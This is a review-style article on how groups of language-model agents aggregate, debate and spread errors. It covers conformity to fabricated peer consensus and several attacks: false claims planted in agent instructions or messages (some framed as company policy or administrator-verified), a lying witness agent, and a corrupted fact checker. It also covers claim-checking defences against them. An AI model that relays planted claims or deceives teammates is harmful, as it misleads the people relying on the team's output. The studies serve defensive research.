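When a vote is split, an aggregator can compare the agents' reasoning instead of counting votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentAuditor, a program that splits each agent's written reasoning into steps and merges steps with the same meaning into a tree that forks wherever the agents diverge. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on every branch, then picks the branch with the sounder facts and logic and moves on to the next fork. In one word problem about pizzas, the auditor rejected a branch that had mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes.

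Agents that repeat the same flawed step form a single branch, so a large majority doesn't automatically win. The auditor can still see how many agents support each branch, so Yang and colleagues trained it on examples in which the size of the majority didn't indicate the right answer.

The tests mostly used three agents running on small Llama or Qwen models. Averaged over four ways of organising the agents and four sets of problems, the auditor was about 3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The most relevant cases are those where the majority was wrong but a minority was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the auditor chose the correct answer in 65% of these cases, while a model that judged the agents' complete answers did so in 7%. The auditor also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities. At these rates, it improves accuracy if there is at least one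 wrong majority with a correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. In the example with three models and 100 questions, it would raise accuracy from 70% to about 88%.

The gain was much smaller when the agents were better. With agents running Qwen2.5-7B, majority voting was already right on about 93% of GSM8K problems, and the auditor added less than one percentage point. The auditor had an advantage over a plain vote because its training included problems of the same kind with known answers. It can't help if all the agents follow the same wrong reasoning, because no branch leads to the right answer.

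### Mixing models from several companies

Using models from several companies is simpler than either remedy, and Liu makes the best case for it. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of one family, and 0.47 for models from different families. At these correlations, four answers from different families are equivalent to 1.66 independent answers, and four from one model are equivalent to 1.32.

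The effect on accuracy was larger than these figures suggest. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the most common of 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, while four different models, each answering once, were right 70% of the time. Some of that gain could have come from adding better models, but a mixed panel still scored 12 to 17 points higher when Liu held the models' average accuracy constant.

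The format of the questions probably explains much of the disagreement with Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found no reliable gain from pooling five models. They used yes-or-no questions because they thought these favoured voting most. But models that get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same wrong answer. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that err separately seldom pick the same one. When all four of Liu's models agreed on an answer to a problem from the MATH-500 set, they were right 99.5% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, unanimous answers were right only 70% of the time.

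Choosing models from different companies is also an unreliable way to get different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Hossain and colleagues found the least overlap between strong and weak models, with an average correlation of only 0.07, but their most diverse group was not always the most accurate. Adding five weak judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges on RewardBench, from 1.88 to 3.83, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A group of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did best.

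A developer should choose models by testing them together on questions with known answers and checking whether their vote beats the best single model. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the three best models together scored 90.0%, no better than the best one alone, and the best five or seven together scored 91.1%.

Mixing models and auditing their reasoning can work together, because a mixed panel is more likely to include a dissenter whose reasoning the auditor can examine. Both depend on at least one model avoiding the mistake. Searching for counter-evidence can help even when every model makes the mistake, because it can bring in a fact that none of the agents had considered. But it is slow. In Wang and colleagues' system, the search typically took 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for producing the original answers. It seems best suited to unanimous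 answers to important questions. None of these studies compared all three remedies on the same questions.

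## Agents that see each other's answers

The shared mistakes described in the previous section arise before agents communicate. Discussion could correct some of them, because an agent that is wrong may read a better argument and change its mind. But reading several wrong answers may also lead an agent to abandon a correct one.

### Debate and plain voting

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate in 2023 to make language models more accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. Every agent answers a question and explains its reasoning, then reads the others' responses as "additional advice" and updates its answer. After a few rounds, the majority answer becomes the group's answer. Early papers reported improvements in arithmetic and strategic reasoning, truthfulness and translation.

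These gains could come from the discussion or from the vote that ends the debate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two by also counting the votes before any discussion. They tested two small models on seven sets of questions, always with five agents running the same model, and tried three forms of debate with two, three or five rounds. The table gives the average percentage of right answers.

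| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72 | 62 |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 77 | 72 |
| Best form of debate, then a vote | 74 | 70 |
| Worst form of debate, then a vote | 66 | 57 |

Debate usually beat a single agent, but on average it never beat a vote on the same agents' initial answers. Debates did worst when a central agent combined the others' responses in each round. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debate both scored 94% on school mathematics, while a single agent scored 76%. Debate slightly beat the vote on some sets of questions. When the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84% on medical questions, compared with 82% for the vote.

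### Why discussion can leave beliefs unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which debate doesn't change an agent's average belief in the right answer. It works like a game with urns. Suppose each of five agents has an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. All the agents then see all five answers, including their own, and add one ball to their urns for each. On average three of the five answers are right, so the expected share of right balls is

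(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

A group whose five answers are all right moves up to 11/15, or 0.73, while a group with only one right answer moves down to 7/15, or 0.47. These movements cancel out over many questions, however many rounds the agents play. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Taking the majority vote of five independent draws raises accuracy from 60% to 68.3%. If the agents vote after one round of discussion instead, accuracy is 67.5%, slightly lower because they have all seen the same five answers and now tend to be right or wrong together.

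The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that each agent has the same average belief as the agents it listens to, which is true if they all start alike and everyone hears everyone. Choi and colleagues extend the result to unlike agents by following a measure for the whole group instead. The second, more important assumption is that every answer adds one ball, whether it is right or wrong and however good the argument for it. People who favour debate disagree, because they expect a sound argument to be easier to recognise than to find. If right answers had arguments good enough to count as two balls each, the average belief in the example would rise from 0.60 to 0.66 in one round. Persuasive arguments for wrong answers would lower it in the same way.

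The theorem leaves open that debate can improve accuracy, but only if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds, which suggests that this seldom happened. One arithmetic result fits the model less well. Five Qwen agents were right 99% of the time when they voted without debating first, but only 67% of the time after three rounds in which they all read each other's answers. A single agent was right 81% of the time.

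Choi and colleagues also tested a version of debate in which agents never gave up a right answer, which requires an answer key. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from 71% to 83%. They also tested two rules that need no answer key. In one, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers, and in the other, agents adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both did better than ordinary debate, but neither reached the 77% of the plain vote.

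### From right to wrong and back

Wynn and colleagues studied debates between models of different ability. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B, and compared the accuracy of their votes before and after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on a test of general knowledge, and in four on school mathematics. Many of the differences could have been due to chance. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, for a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents on general knowledge. On the same questions, a group with one agent of each kind improved from 58% to 63%.

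More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and more likely in the second round than in the first. A group that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose, so this imbalance doesn't by itself show that agents prefer bad arguments. A fairer comparison is between the share of right answers the agents lose and the share of wrong answers they correct.

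*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both shares for four small open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then saw the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons, and answered again. In one condition, all six peers gave the right answer. In another, all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed condition, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The table shows the percentages.

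| Model | Right answers lost, mixed peers | Right answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 96 | 56 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 80 | 44 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 52 | 61 | 24 | 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| All four | 16 | 63 | 33 | 52 |

Compared with mixed peers, unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers that models abandoned by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised the share of wrong answers that models corrected by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the right answer was already the most popular one among the mixed peers. A model that always followed the crowd would have corrected most of its mistakes in the mixed condition, leaving little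 room for unanimous right peers to improve its answers. Qwen came close to always following the crowd. The questions that a model first got wrong were also probably harder, and the model saw only six answers, with no explanation of how to reach them.

Giving way to six peers isn't always a mistake either. If they are independent and reasonably competent, their agreement is good evidence. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time and reacts to unanimous peers like the average model in the table. If the peers are right with probability r, whether or not the agent is, their influence helps on balance when

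0.30 × 0.52 × r > 0.70 × 0.63 × (1 − r)

that is, when they are right more than about 74% of the time. The models couldn't know how often the simulated peers were right. The lost answers therefore measure how easily agreement sways a model, and whether this does harm depends on the peers. Real peers on the same model may well agree because they share a mistake.

Telling a model that others agree can influence it more than their arguments do. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently alone. When it read three unattributed arguments for the same wrong answer, it switched on 36% of questions. Adding a sentence that said all three perspectives agreed raised this to 81%. Naming the models that had written the arguments made no further difference.

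Reid and colleagues linked conformity to training that makes models agreeable to users, but Kumarappan and Mujoo found that models without that training conform too. They compared four families of models before and after such training, under three kinds of pressure. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the models conformed at least as often before the training as after it. Leaving out that training apparently wouldn't eliminate conformity, though different training could still reduce it.

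### One message against the receiver's own evidence

In many teams of agents, one agent drafts an answer and a second checks it and writes the final version, without any debate. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is safe when the second agent has the evidence needed to notice an error. They used five models as the second agent and five sets of tasks, including database queries and questions that require combining several passages. Each model had the relevant passages or database descriptions, and answered with and without the first agent's message.

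Receivers could find the right answer from their own evidence in 2,667 cases. When given the sender's message, they answered wrongly in 297 of these cases, or 11%. The highest rate for any combination of model and task was 32%. These figures include messages that were right, so the rate for wrong messages alone must be higher. In a sample of 82 of the 297 wrong answers, 77 matched the sender's specific mistake.

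Several further tests narrow down the cause:

- The receivers lost about as many answers when the message was labelled "unverified tool output" as when it came from a teammate. Deference to a colleague therefore doesn't seem to explain the effect.
- Answering a second time without a message rarely did any harm. On database queries, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 right answers after reading the message and 2 without it.
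- When Gong and colleagues reversed a message's conclusion but kept most of its text, accuracy followed the conclusion in all 11 combinations they tried.

Annotators read a sample of written reasoning from two of the stronger models and found that the receivers typically cited the right passage but still adopted the sender's answer. Telling the models to prioritize the evidence didn't reduce the losses, and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and made others worse.

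Removing the messages isn't a solution, because right messages help. For receivers with their own evidence, the gains and losses nearly cancelled, leaving an average effect of −0.6 percentage points that was indistinguishable from zero. On database queries, removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 points and removing a right one lowered it by about 20.7. A program that deletes suspicious messages is therefore worth using only if the share of deleted messages that are actually wrong exceeds

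20.7 / (20.7 + 10.9) = 66%

On one of the sets of passage questions, where a wrong message did less damage, the threshold was 94%.

A message with a wrong conclusion can also contain useful working. In one test, the model kimi-k2.6 sent 87 messages with wrong answers. These lowered receivers' scores by 23 points on the 18 questions the receivers could solve alone, but raised scores by 19 points on the other 69. This is a reason to pass on evidence and intermediate steps separately from the conclusion, so that the receiver can use them without copying the conclusion.

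### Right working and a wrong answer

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, report a more extreme version of this failure, in which a model works out the right answer and then states its peers' wrong one. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22,500 runs. The model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a log full of irrelevant entries. The prompt always contained a wrong code as a preliminary guess. In some runs it also included a claim that two or more named models had all agreed on the wrong code and would review the answer. These reviewers existed only in the prompt.

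With software problems as background text, GPT-5.4 was right 100% of the time when the prompt mentioned no reviewers, 97% with one reviewer who endorsed nothing, and 23% with two who agreed on the wrong code. Gemini's accuracy fell from 100% to 83%, while Claude's stayed at 100%. With another kind of background text, Claude found the right code only about half the time, but it still never adopted the wrong one.

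The evidence that GPT-5.4 had worked out the right answer is weaker than the evidence that it conformed. Another model scored how many of the log's three key facts GPT-5.4 cited in its reasoning. With two reviewers, the average score was 68% of the maximum, though only 23% of the answers were right. But the score was 99% without reviewers, and a model can cite two of the three facts without finding the code, so some of the wrong answers may come from reasoning that stopped early. On a different background text, GPT-5.4 cited almost none of the facts even when it was always right, so its written reasoning there can't show what it had worked out.

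In the software setting, GPT-5.4's accuracy was higher with five reviewers (37%) than with three (30%), although the mix of named models also changed. The order in which the prompt listed the reviewers also affected accuracy. In one case, swapping two of them raised it from 37% to 61%.

### Larger groups

Whether extra agents help may depend on how many of them start out right. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu let groups of small open models revise their answers repeatedly after seeing how the others had voted. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right ended with 71% to 100% accuracy, while those that started mostly wrong ended with 0% to 32%. Using a simple calculation from the models' measured behaviour, Hu put the turning point at about 36% to 39% right answers at the start. Increasing the groups from 6 agents to 24 made no difference.

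In the urn model, a group that starts with 70% right answers should stay at 70% on average, but in Hu's groups the majority view grew stronger. These findings are hard to reconcile on individual questions. They can agree over a whole test, where gains on easy questions may offset losses on hard ones. The unchanged average would then hide that discussion makes groups more certain of their mistakes on the hard questions.

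*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of group size, and it used a task with no right answer. Two agents at a time each chose one of two words, such as "her" or "his". They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't, and each remembered its last five encounters. The researchers measured how four models responded to every possible memory and then simulated populations of many sizes.

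In small groups, chance could decide which word everyone adopted. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. This took two agents for one model and pair of words, and around 10,000 for another. Groups sometimes settled on a word that individual agents didn't prefer. Single agents running Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". Individual preferences between "her" and "his" were nearly identical across the four models, yet groups settled on "her" with two models and "his" with the other two.

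Neither word is correct, so these results don't show whether larger groups are more accurate. The agents were also rewarded for matching each other, which made conformity the right strategy. The study still gives a reason to be cautious about agreement, because a thousand agents that reach the same conclusion in every run may only be showing a bias that their interaction created. A test with five agents might not reveal that bias.

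### Decisive facts that stay private

Groups can also fail because agents pay too little attention to information that only one of them has. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that all members know favour a wrong option, while facts each known to only one member would reveal the right one.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents. Each group discussed a choice between two options, in decisions such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Each model completed 400 rounds. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups running the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Random choice would have been right half the time, so most models did worse than chance.

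HiddenBench, which Siboni and colleagues used to test their router, has 65 tasks of this kind. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) created it in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Larger groups did worse, and neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did.

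Decisive facts are easy to withhold when each seems unimportant on its own. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire has blocked the truck. North Hill is the only safe choice, but no agent can tell this from its own fact. For example, the agent that knows the height of the river has not heard about the dam, so the height seems unimportant to it.

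According to Li and colleagues, agents could usually combine the facts once someone had stated them, but failed because they settled on the option supported by the facts they all had, without asking what the others knew. People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. Discussion helped both, unlike in many of the debates above, because here the participants had different evidence to exchange.

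The 85% for Mythos 5 and the 30.1% average on HiddenBench aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the number of options differ. Li and colleagues also chose most of their tasks by running GPT-4.1 and keeping those that its agents could solve with all the facts but not with only their own share. Anthropic's result still suggests that a more capable model can overcome much of the problem, although Mythos 5 groups scored well below a single agent with all the facts.

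### Why more scepticism can't cure both failures

Making agents more sceptical of each other might reduce conformity, but it would make hidden-profile tasks harder, because in those tasks the group has to believe one member with an unusual fact over the apparent consensus. Anthropic also tested the opposite skill, discounting an unreliable source, by having an agent choose routes from the overlapping reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 was right about 85% of the time even when that scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

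A small calculation shows the conflict. Suppose the shared facts favour option A at odds of 4 to 1, and one agent reports a private fact that favours B. An honest agent would make such a report with probability 0.8 if B were better and 0.05 if A were. A liar would make it in either case. If a listener assumes that 10% of agents lie, the report multiplies the odds of B by

(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) = 5.7

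which is enough to outweigh the shared facts. If the listener assumes that 20% lie, the factor is only 3.5, and the listener stays with A. The trusting listener follows the honest witness and also the liar, and the wary one rejects both. No setting in between separates them, because the two reports are identical.

The listener needs information about the particular source or claim. In the scout test, a false report eventually contradicted those of the honest scouts, so an attentive agent could learn whom to ignore. Anthropic points to human institutions that make similar distinctions, such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents could make a simple distinction between conclusions and facts. The six peers in Qu and colleagues' test offered only a conclusion, while the agent that knew about the dam had a new fact to contribute.

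Specific information also helped in the handoff experiments. When Gong and colleagues told receivers exactly where the sender had gone wrong, accuracy rose more than with any other change to the message. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help at all.

### Private answers before discussion

Reid and colleagues suggested hiding the other answers until each agent has given its own. The experiments show that this works only if the system then uses those first answers. In Qu and colleagues' test, each model answered privately and could still see that answer when it read its peers' answers, yet the models gave up 63% of their right answers when the peers all gave the same wrong one. Gong and colleagues also found that answering first gave no protection when the receiver could revise its answer after seeing the message. By contrast, a plain vote that counted only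 private first answers outperformed debate in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

A record of first answers also shows which agents changed their minds. It would be useful to undo only the harmful changes, but Hu points out that these are difficult to identify, because a change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. Hu measured how well signals such as a model's stated confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions. A filter based on confidence could stop about 95% of harmful changes only by also blocking most of the useful ones. The filter needs outside information, such as a search or a test of the code, and the record shows which answers to check this way.

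Prompts are an unreliable substitute. Wynn and colleagues told agents they would be rewarded only for correct answers, but the agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, an extra reflection step made models less likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

A dissenting peer was much more effective. When one peer in Kumarappan and Mujoo's test argued for the right answer, the share of questions on which the model gave in fell by 54 to 73 percentage points. But the model in that test already knew the answer. In Hu's groups, where most agents started out wrong, the majority overruled a correct minority in 71% to 100% of the cases examined. Developers also can't appoint a correct dissenter without knowing the answer, although they can avoid presenting a divided panel as unanimous.

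For hidden-profile tasks, a vote on first answers would be the worst choice. Before discussion, only 8% to 22% of answers on HiddenBench were right, depending on the model, because each agent had seen mainly the misleading shared facts. The agents should privately record their evidence instead. Siboni and colleagues' router, which passed on evidence without the senders' conclusions, did roughly this and greatly improved accuracy on HiddenBench. A system could combine the two remedies: agents would list everything they know, answer privately from the pooled list, and then vote. None of these experiments tested that sequence on both kinds of task. It should do little harm where all the agents have the same evidence, since pooling would add nothing and the vote would proceed as before.

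## A false claim spreading through a group of agents

The debate experiments counted how many agents changed their answers, but finding out how one mistake takes over a group requires following it from agent to agent. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single false claim, such as the wrong name for a data source. The paper counts an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

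They define a false consensus as one in which the share of agents that have adopted the claim rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. This definition excludes mistakes that a group considers briefly and then drops. It also ignores how confident the agents are, so it is narrower than the meaning of false consensus in the first section.

### Equations for the spread

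The equations resemble those for an infectious disease. In each round, a message from an agent that holds the claim persuades a reader with probability β, and an agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ. Write s for the probability that an agent currently holds the claim. Then

chance of new adoption, f = 1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…

next s = (1 − δ)s + (1 − s)f

where the first line has one factor for each agent whose messages the reader sees.

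Suppose five agents all read each other, and one of them starts with the claim. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to a group of this kind. After one round, each of the other four holds the claim with probability 0.37. In the second round, each of them reads the first agent, which still holds it with probability 0.975, and three others at 0.37:

f = 1 − (1 − 0.37 × 0.975)(1 − 0.37 × 0.37)³ = 0.59

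s = 0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.59 = 0.73

The table continues this calculation and repeats it for other networks of five agents with the same β and δ. It gives the average percentage of agents that hold the claim.

| Network | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 20 | 49 | 78 | 92 | 96 |
| Hub with four workers, claim starts at the hub | 20 | 49 | 66 | 77 | 83 |
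| Hub with four workers, claim starts at a worker | 20 | 27 | 39 | 53 | 66 |
| One-way chain, claim starts at the first agent | 20 | 27 | 34 | 40 | 48 |

If false consensus means more than 75% for three rounds in a row, the fully connected group has reached it by round 4.

While few agents hold the claim, it grows if βρ > δ, where ρ is the network's spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. The spectral radius is 4 for five fully connected agents, 2 for a hub with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain. With δ at 0.025, the claim dies out in the fully connected group only if β falls below 0.025/4, or about 0.6%.

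The condition is a poor warning for chains. ρ is 0 for a chain, so the condition never predicts growth, but a false claim can still travel down the chain once and reach the last agent. In the model the claim would eventually fade, though most workflows would have finished long before then.

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ by giving one of five agents a random codeword and checking whose outputs contained it over five rounds. This measures copying, which is easier to observe than belief. The fitted β was 0.92 for a chain, 0.67 for a hub and 0.37 for a fully connected group. By the end, the codeword had reached 92%, 100% and 98% of the agents, respectively, so the networks differed much less than in the table. An agent with only one source seems to pass on nearly everything from it. The low β in the fully connected group may also come from the formula, which treats each neighbour's message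 as an independent attempt at persuasion, even though four messages with the same codeword are hardly independent.

The equations closely matched the codeword's spread. On logs of attacks with false claims, the predicted share of agents was typically off by about 17 percentage points, so the model describes real cascades only roughly.

### One outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then planted a claim in teams of three or four agents built with six popular frameworks. The claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, was in the first agent's instructions. Every agent adopted it in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. The teams included reviewers, but they did not reliably stop it. The agents may have had no way of knowing that the notice was outdated, in which case it was reasonable to pass it on. The result is therefore stronger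 evidence that such teams relay instructions faithfully than that they judge them poorly.

In the two frameworks with a hub, all the agents adopted the claim when it started at the hub. When it started at a worker, the adoption rate was 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. The calculation gave a much smaller gap, 83% against 66%, probably because its model assumes that a hub believes its workers as readily as they believe the hub, while a real coordinator decides which results to pass on.

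False claims also spread more often when they appeared to come from an authority. In another experiment, an attacker inserted a false claim into the agents' ordinary messages. When the claim was worded plainly, it reached the team's final product in at most about 12% of runs in all settings but one, where the figure was 47%. When the attacker presented it as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it reached the final product in 85% to 100% of runs, except in CrewAI, where the figure was 32% to 52%.

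Xie and colleagues also argue that errors are harder to correct later. As evidence, they report that a team had produced 1.0 round of contaminated work when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. But more mistakes accumulate the longer a correction takes to arrive, so these figures don't show whether agents resist later corrections more.

The proposed defence is a program that reads every message before delivery. It splits the message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts the record, the program blocks the message and asks the sender to rewrite it. In the mode that uses the least compute, the program labels other new claims as unverified and lets them through. In the strictest mode, it checks all of these claims against a knowledge base.

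The results in the table are averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. A product counts as usable only if it is also free of the false claim.

| Defence | Free of the false claim | Usable product | Tokens per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Program screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim-by-claim, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
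| Claim-by-claim, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Screening whole messages mostly kept products clean by stopping the work. The claim-by-claim defence had to block false claims to be effective. In a separate test, the program detected false claims without blocking them, and only 3% of products were clean, about the same as with no defence. The defence was weakest in LangGraph, where false security alerts still got through in 23% of runs. The strictest mode also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves, and a company may have no such reference for its agents' claims.

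The fitted equations also suggest that the defence only slowed the claim's spread in AutoGen, a fully connected framework. It lowered β from 0.26 to 0.05, and the final adoption rate from 76% to 17% or less. But the fitted δ was 0, so βρ was still larger than δ, and under the model the claim would keep spreading in a longer task.

### Network shape and ordinary mistakes

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) replaces the single β with a separate probability, for each pair of agents, that one adopts a false claim from the other. This probability rises with the sender's confidence and network influence, and falls if the two agents' answers disagree. Adding up these probabilities for each agent and averaging over the group gives a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. If each of six agents reads the other five and adopts a false claim from each with probability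 0.2, the reproduction number is 5 × 0.2 = 1. False claims should multiply when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

Jamshidi had six agents, running on three different models, answer 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. The amplification factor is the error rate in the last round divided by the error rate in the first. The table shows results under attack for a ring, a fully connected group and a network in which a few agents have most of the links.

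| Network | False claims | Amplification factor | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Fully connected | 12.6% | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| A few hubs | 13.9% | 1.45 | 1.21 |

The ranking agrees with the equations of Xie and colleagues: more routes and more central agents help a claim spread. But errors in the ring grew by 18%, while a reproduction number of 0.86 implies that they should have faded. This may be because agents also make new mistakes in every round, which the reproduction number leaves out.

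In Jamshidi's tests, errors grew only under attack. Without an attack, the amplification factor was 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another, for what appears to be the same condition. The factor was 1.28 when one compromised agent planted false claims, and 1.12 when two agents planted matching ones. The pair planted fewer claims in total, so the lower factor doesn't show that collusion is less effective. The highest factor, 1.45, came from corrupting the program that checked facts. The cascades in the six frameworks also all began with a claim that researchers had planted, in that case to imitate an ordinary mistake, so neither study shows that a group amplifies the mistakes its members make on their own.

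An amplification factor is also a poor guide to whether a group is worse than a single agent. In Jamshidi's overall comparison of methods, errors in the undefended group grew by a factor of 1.34, but the group still had a lower error rate than one agent (11.8% versus 13.1%). Jamshidi's defence reduced the group's rate to 7.2% by checking claims against outside evidence, trusting unreliable agents less and disconnecting the worst ones. Outside checks alone reduced it to 8.9%, which was most of the improvement.

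Neither model represents the trade-off in choosing a network. A one-way chain slows a false claim down, but its last agent can't send a correction back to the first. A hub can stop a worker's mistake from spreading, but it can also send its own mistake to everyone. Connecting every agent to every other gives both a false claim and its correction the most routes. Both models track only the false claim, and treat correction as either a fixed rate of recovery or something a defence adds. A test of how a true claim competes with a false one would have to give the agents evidence for both.

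### One false witness among five

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) set up such a contest in *When Truth Is Distributed*. They wrote 120 stories in which people move an object between containers, and showed each of five agents only part of each story. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the green pantry. No agent sees all three moves. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move, but neither can tell that it was the last.

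The agents first answered alone, then read each other's testimony and discussed it for three rounds. In the second condition, the agent in Hannah's position lied about where the object ended up. Yan and colleagues ran every story with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, for a total of 360 runs per condition. They counted the votes of the other four agents.

| Final vote of the other four agents | All honest | One false witness |
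|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the false location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No consensus | 22.5% | 42.2% |

No group had a majority for the truth before the agents read each other's testimony. Communication therefore made the honest groups' success possible, but it also allowed the lie to influence other agents. About 85% of the final gap in correct majorities between honest groups and groups with a liar had appeared by the time the agents finished reading the testimony. Discussion then strengthened whichever side was ahead, raising the share of correct majorities by 11 points in honest groups and the share of false majorities by 16 points in groups with a liar.

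The fall from 72.5% to 14.2% overstates how badly the agents reasoned. Yan and colleagues built the stories so that, after a lie, either Hannah or Lucas could be the unreliable one. The agents knew only that at most one witness might be unreliable, so a perfect reasoner would probably have answered "unknown", which the agents were allowed to do. The 43% of groups that settled on the false location are better evidence of failure than the 42% that reached no consensus.

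The false testimony was much more persuasive than the true testimony. The remaining three agents referred to Hannah's and Lucas's accounts about equally often, but 71% of their statements adopted Hannah's conclusion and 25% adopted Lucas's. The kind of lie may explain part of this difference. In the most damaging kind, used in a third of the stories, Hannah claimed that someone moved the object again after its real last move. An agent that believes every witness will then choose the false location, because it can treat Lucas's true report as describing an earlier move.

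Yan and colleagues also traced each statement back to the original testimony it relied on. Of the agents that relied only on the true testimony in the first round of discussion, 83% had taken up the false testimony by the second, while 38% of those that relied only on the false testimony had taken up the true one. Agents also increasingly cited each other's versions of the false testimony. By the third round, statements that relied only on the false testimony were on average 2.7 steps removed from it, compared with 1.3 steps for the true testimony.

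In a further experiment with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. When it left without testifying, the other four agents found the true location in 93 of the 120 stories, so they usually did not need its evidence. They found it in only 37 when the witness left after giving false testimony, and in 31 when it stayed and kept lying. A single false report therefore caused nearly all of the drop. In the last round of the discussions held after the witness had lied and left, 273 honest agents still referred to its testimony, and 197 of them adopted its conclusion.

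The false testimony stayed on a public board that the honest agents reread in every round, so the experiment can't show how much of the claim's persistence came from their relaying it and how much came from the original report. Removing a compromised agent from a team is not enough if its reports stay in the shared record.

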